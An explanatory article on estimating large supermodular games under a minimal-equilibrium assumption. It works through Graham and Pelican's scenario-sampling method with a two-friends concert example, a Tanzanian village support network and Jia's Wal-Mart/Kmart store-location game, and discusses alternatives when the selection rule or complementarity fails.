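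## How are large games estimated with the minimal equilibrium?

Economists often observe what people or firms chose and want to infer how strongly each choice depended on the others. If the game has several equilibria, the payoffs alone don't determine how probable the observed choices were. Assuming that players always reach the minimal equilibrium solves this problem. *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games* (Graham and Pelican, 2023) shows how to calculate the probability of the observed choices by simulation, even in a game with more than 13,000 decisions. The estimates can be misleading if players reach a different equilibrium or if their choices are not complements.

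### Two friends and a concert

Graham and Pelican introduce the problem with two friends who each decide whether to go to a concert. Friend t chooses yₜ = 1 to go or yₜ = 0 to stay at home, and receives

yₜ × (Xₜ′β + δ × (the other friend's choice) − Uₜ).

Here Xₜ′β is the part of the friend's taste that a researcher can predict from observed characteristics, such as age. The shock Uₜ is a dislike of such concerts that both friends know about but the researcher doesn't. The parameter δ ≥ 0 is the value of company. The researcher sees the characteristics and choices of many pairs and wants to estimate β and δ. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the values that make the observed choices most probable.

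Suppose X′β = 0 and δ = 1 for everyone, and the shocks are independent standard normal variables. With probability 0.5, a friend's shock is below 0 and the friend goes whatever the other does. With probability 0.159, the shock is above 1 and the friend never goes. With probability 0.341, the shock is between 0 and 1 and the friend goes only if the other does.

| Outcome | Probability in the minimal equilibrium | Probability in the greatest equilibrium |
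|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0.591 | 0.708 |
| Exactly one goes | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Neither goes | 0.250 | 0.133 |

The two columns differ by 0.341² ≈ 0.117, the probability that each friend wants to go only if the other goes. In that case, both going and both staying at home are equilibria. Every other case has only one equilibrium. Without a selection rule, the model implies only that the probability of both friends going is between 0.591 and 0.708, so there is no single likelihood to maximise.

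A simple regression doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the researcher predicts each friend's choice from the other's with a probit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no choices with normal shocks. If all pairs play the minimal equilibrium, a friend goes with probability 0.88 when the other goes and 0.24 when the other doesn't. The regression would then estimate δ at about 1.89, almost twice its true value. The estimate is too high because the other friend's choice is partly a response to the first friend's taste.

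Graham and Pelican assume the minimal equilibrium, which they consider most natural for "opt in" decisions, and suggest the greatest for "opt out" ones.

### Why large games need a special method

The three ranges for each friend's shock give nine combinations, which Graham and Pelican call scenarios. The equilibria are the same throughout a scenario, so the likelihood of an outcome is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is the minimal equilibrium. Both friends going is the minimal equilibrium in three of the nine scenarios.

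Adding up every scenario soon becomes impossible as the group grows. Three friends have 4³ = 64 scenarios, while 20 people who each respond to the number of others acting have 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

Simple simulation doesn't work either. A program could draw shocks at random, find the minimal equilibrium for each draw and count how many of these equilibria match the data. But 500 yes-or-no decisions have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible outcomes, so almost none would match. Earlier simulation methods, by Brian Krauth and by Adriaan Soetevent and Peter Kooreman, were for groups of about 20 or 30 people.

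### Scenario sampling

Graham and Pelican's program draws only shocks for which the observed profile y is the minimal equilibrium, and then corrects for having chosen them in this way. Each run has four steps:

1. For every player who didn't act, draw a shock from the range in which staying out is best when the others play y.
2. Take the next player who did act, and hold this player at 0. Treat the acting players who have no shock yet as certain to act, and find the minimal equilibrium. Let h be what the held-out player would gain from acting at this equilibrium, before subtracting the shock.
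3. Draw the held-out player's shock from the range up to h. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every player has a shock.
4. Multiply together the probabilities of all the ranges used in the draws.

The average of these products over many runs estimates the likelihood.

For two friends who both went to the concert, the program starts with friend 1. Since it treats friend 2 as certain to go, h is 1, and it draws friend 1's shock from the range up to 1, which has probability 0.841. The next step depends on the result:

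| Friend 1's shock | Chance of this draw | Friend 1's choice if friend 2 stays at home | h for friend 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0 | 0.594 | Goes | 1 | 0.841 × 0.841 = 0.708 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.406 | Stays at home | 0 | 0.841 × 0.5 = 0.421 |

The average product is 0.594 × 0.708 + 0.406 × 0.421 = 0.591, which is the correct likelihood. Every run contributes a positive number, so even a few runs give a usable estimate.

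To see why h is the right threshold, suppose the held-out player's shock is above h. Then the player doesn't want to act at the equilibrium found in step 2, so it is still an equilibrium when the player is free to choose. It lies below y, so y is not minimal. If the shock is at or below h, the player wants to act there, and iteration from the bottom continues up to y. Graham and Pelican also prove that the program can reach every scenario in which y is the minimal equilibrium.

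To try other parameter values, the program can reuse the scenarios it has drawn. It calculates each scenario's probability at the new values and divides that by the probability of drawing the scenario originally. The result changes smoothly with the parameters, so the program can use derivatives to search over hundreds of parameters at once. Most of the computing time is spent finding minimal equilibria, one for each acting player in each run.

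The estimated likelihood is correct on average, but its logarithm, which the program maximises, is too low on average. For the two friends, the logarithm from a single run averages −0.557, while the true value is −0.525. More runs reduce this error.

### Tests on simulated data

Graham and Pelican tested the method on artificial data in which players respond to their friends in a random network and the true δ is 0.2. One design had 100 separate games of 20 players, and the other had a single game of 500.

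| | 100 games of 20 players | One game of 500 players |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of δ with 1 run | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| Average estimate of δ with 100 runs | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Standard deviation with 100 runs | 0.033 | 0.051 |
| 95% confidence intervals that contain the true δ, with 100 runs | 93.6% | 87.2% |

The average estimate is close to the truth in both designs, while simple probit estimates are clearly wrong. The confidence intervals are reliable only when there are many games, a case covered by standard statistical theory because separate games are independent observations. In a single large game, all the choices may depend on one another, and there is no theory yet for how the estimates behave. The estimates in that design are noticeably skewed.

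### Who helps whom in a Tanzanian village

Graham and Pelican then applied the method to Nyakatoke, a village in Tanzania where Joachim De Weerdt had asked all adults whom they could rely on for help. Each of 116 households decides whether to form a link to each of the 115 others, which makes 13,340 decisions. A link from one household to another is worth more if other households have links to both, perhaps because those households can monitor the relationship. The parameter δ measures how much each such household adds to the link's value. The game is supermodular when δ is not negative, and its minimal equilibrium is the equilibrium network with the fewest links.

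The model has 243 parameters, most of which allow households to differ in how readily they form links and how attractive they are to others. The table shows three of the estimates.

| | Simple probit | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supporting household (δ) | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.127 | 0.146 |
| Parents, children or siblings | 1.485 | 1.511 | 1.509 | 1.510 |
| Each kilometre of distance | −1.375 | −1.396 | −1.420 | −1.394 |

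With 100 runs, one more supporting household is worth about as much as living 100 metres closer, and a close family tie is worth about ten supporting households. Taking the game into account lowers δ by 20 per cent compared with the probit estimate. (Graham and Pelican put the reduction at about 10 per cent, which fits their estimate from a single run.)

The estimates for family ties and distance change little with the number of runs, but δ varies between 0.127 and 0.166, although Graham and Pelican describe the estimates as remarkably insensitive. The standard error of δ with 100 runs is 0.031, and even that is rough because the data come from a single network. They estimated the model only for the minimal equilibrium, so it isn't clear how much δ depends on that choice.

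### Two chains in 2,065 counties

*What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (Jia 2008) estimates a game in which Wal-Mart and Kmart choose where to open stores among 2,065 small and medium-sized US counties. Stores of the same chain are complements, since a store earns more when its chain has others nearby, for example because they share distribution and advertising costs. Stores of different chains are substitutes, since a store earns less when the rival is in the same county. Reversing the order on Kmart's choices makes the game supermodular, but this works only with two rivals. Jia left out Target, the third-largest chain, which had few stores in these counties.

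Finding even one chain's best response is difficult, because there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of counties. Jia starts from a condition that every best plan must meet. The chain has a store in county m exactly when

Xₘ + 2δ · Σ (Dₗ / Zₘₗ) ≥ 0.

Here Xₘ is what a store in county m would earn if the chain had no other stores, δ is the strength of the chain effect, Dₗ is 1 if the chain has a store in county l, and Zₘₗ is the distance between counties m and l. The sum covers all counties other than m. The formula includes a factor of 2 because a store in county m gains from its neighbours and also adds to their profits.

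More stores elsewhere make a store in county m more worthwhile, so the condition defines a monotone map on plans. Iterating this map from the smallest and largest plans gives lower and upper bounds, respectively, on the best plan. The program then compares all the plans between these bounds.

This comparison is necessary because a plan can meet the condition without being the best. Suppose a store in either of two counties would lose 1 on its own, and each store adds 0.8 to the other's profit. Opening neither store meets the condition, and so does opening both, since −1 + 2 × 0.8 is positive. But opening both would lose 0.4 in total. If each store added 1.2 instead, opening both would earn 0.4 and be the better plan.

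Jia finds an equilibrium by letting the chains respond to each other in turn, starting with no Wal-Mart stores. Wal-Mart then only adds stores and Kmart only closes them, until they reach the equilibrium that is most profitable for Kmart. This is the minimal equilibrium when the order on Kmart's strategies is reversed. Starting with no Kmart stores gives the greatest equilibrium, which is best for Wal-Mart.

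Jia looked for the parameters at which simulated equilibria best match features of the data, such as the number of stores and how closely they cluster, and did not calculate a likelihood. Jia estimated the parameters separately for 1988 and 1997 under three selection rules. In the table, a lower misfit means a better match.

| | Equilibrium best for Kmart | Equilibrium best for Wal-Mart | Wal-Mart favoured in the South, Kmart elsewhere |
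|---|---|---|---|
| Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart's profit, 1988 | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| Wal-Mart's effect on Kmart's profit, 1997 | −0.74 | −0.77 | −0.59 |
| Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart's profit, 1988 | −1.10 | −1.18 | −1.13 |
| Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart's profit, 1997 | −0.68 | −0.74 | −0.59 |
| Misfit, 1988 | 120.3 | 120.8 | 136.7 |
| Misfit, 1997 | 108.7 | 105.0 | 103.9 |

Under every rule, Wal-Mart's competitive effect on Kmart grew between 1988 and 1997, while Kmart's effect on Wal-Mart shrank. No rule fits the data best in both years, as the regional rule fits worst in 1988 and best in 1997. Jia did not formally test these differences in fit.

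The selection rule matters little here because the minimal and greatest equilibria are almost the same. With the parameters from the first column, they differ in 1.4 per cent of counties in 1988 and 1.6 per cent in 1997. Without the chain effect, a county would have two equilibria only if either chain could make a profit there alone but neither could if both were there. This is rare when the chains have different strengths. Wal-Mart did better in the South and near its Arkansas headquarters, and Kmart did better in larger markets and the Midwest. Multiple equilibria might be more common in big cities, whose stores Jia took as given.

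### If players reach a different equilibrium

For the two friends, assuming the wrong equilibrium matters more. Suppose all pairs play the greatest equilibrium, with X′β = 0 and δ = 1 as before, but a researcher assumes that they play the minimal one. With X′β = 0.34 and δ = 0.81, the researcher's model matches the frequencies of all three outcomes exactly, so the researcher can't detect the mistake from the model's fit. The researcher would conclude that having a friend there raises the probability of going by 0.24, from 0.635 to 0.875. The true increase is 0.34, from 0.5 to 0.841.

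Predictions depend on the selection rule even when the parameters are correct. If a discount raises X′β from 0 to 0.5, the probability that both friends go rises by 0.22 in the minimal equilibrium and by 0.16 in the greatest equilibrium.

One solution is to report a range of estimates. Without a selection rule, the frequencies in this example are compatible with any δ from 0.81 to 1. The estimate is at one end of this range if players are assumed to play the minimal equilibrium, and at the other if they are assumed to play the greatest.

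Miyauchi (2016), in *Structural estimation of pairwise stable networks with nonnegative externality*, applies this approach to friendships among US students. A network is pairwise stable if nobody wants to drop a friend and no two people who aren't friends would both like to be. When links never make other links less valuable, the stable networks form a complete lattice. The average number of links in the data, for example, must lie between the averages the model predicts for the least and greatest stable networks. Miyauchi can rule out parameters that violate such inequalities. He finds that ignoring students' preference for clustered friendships overestimates their preference for friends of their own race.

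Uetake and Watanabe (2013), in *Estimating Supermodular Games Using Rationalizable Strategies*, assume only that each player's choice is rationalizable, not that players reach an equilibrium. One friend might therefore go to the concert wrongly believing that the other will too. The minimal and greatest equilibria still bound what players do. In the concert example, each friend goes with a probability between 0.671 and 0.787.

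Researchers can also estimate which equilibrium players choose. Daniel Ackerberg and Gautam Gowrisankaran did this in 2006 for banks adopting an electronic payment system. They assumed that each network of banks was in one of the two extreme equilibria with a certain probability. According to Jia, they found that having several equilibria had little economic importance in their data.

The outcome frequencies for similar pairs of friends fit either rule, so such estimates need more information. Something that affects only one friend's choice can help. When one friend is abroad, the other goes with probability F(X′β), where F is the distribution function of the shocks. When one friend works at the venue and is certain to be there, the other goes with probability F(X′β + δ). Neither probability depends on the selection rule, so together they determine X′β and δ. In the example, the two probabilities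 are 0.5 and 0.841. If both friends go in 65 per cent of ordinary pairs, then the pairs with two equilibria choose the greatest one about half the time.

### If the choices are not complements

Friends may make the same choice because they have similar tastes. The frequencies in the minimal equilibrium (0.591, 0.159 and 0.250) would also arise if the friends had no influence on each other and their shocks had a correlation of about 0.85. Graham and Pelican assume independent shocks, so their method would attribute the friends' similar choices to influence. Information about one friend also helps distinguish influence from similar tastes. If the friends merely have similar tastes, whether one goes doesn't depend on whether the other is abroad for an unrelated reason.

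The same problem could affect Jia's estimates. A chain's stores may cluster because they benefit one another, or because neighbouring counties share favourable conditions missing from the data. Jia notes that researchers could in principle distinguish the two explanations by looking at small independent shops. These shops don't benefit from a chain, so any unexplained clustering among them would suggest shared conditions, but Jia found this test too difficult to carry out.

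If a chain's stores in different counties mainly take customers from one another, the chain effect is negative. The map on plans is then no longer monotone, and the bounds on the best plan may be wrong. Jia considers a negative chain effect unlikely, because few customers drive more than 10 to 15 miles for this kind of shopping, while the median distance to the nearest store of the same chain was 21 miles for Wal-Mart and 27 for Kmart.

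Ellickson, Houghton and Timmins (2007), in *Estimating Network Economies in Retail Chains*, include Target as well, using a method that doesn't require solving the game. The method assumes that each chain's actual stores are at least as profitable as the alternatives it could have chosen, given its rivals' stores. It works for any number of rivals. In a later version, Ellickson and colleagues find that Kmart and Target benefit most from having their own stores nearby, while Wal-Mart's advantage is less local.

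Complementarity can also hold in some groups but not others within the same data, as in the Indian villages Wang studied. Households in Wang's main model have private information and respond to what they expect their neighbours to do. The researcher can first estimate these expectations from observed choices, then estimate how households respond to them. This doesn't require a selection rule, but predicting the effects of a new policy does, unless the researcher reports a range or, like Wang, plans for the worst case.

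Before estimating a network game, a researcher can check for strategic interaction with the test that Pelican and Graham develop in *An Optimal Test for Strategic Interaction in Social and Economic Network Formation*. The test allows for people who form or attract more links than others and for people who prefer links to certain types. Without interaction, whether a link forms does not depend on which other links exist, so there is only one equilibrium and the researcher can work out what the data should look like without a selection rule. Evidence of interaction would justify estimating a game, but would not show which equilibrium the players had reached.
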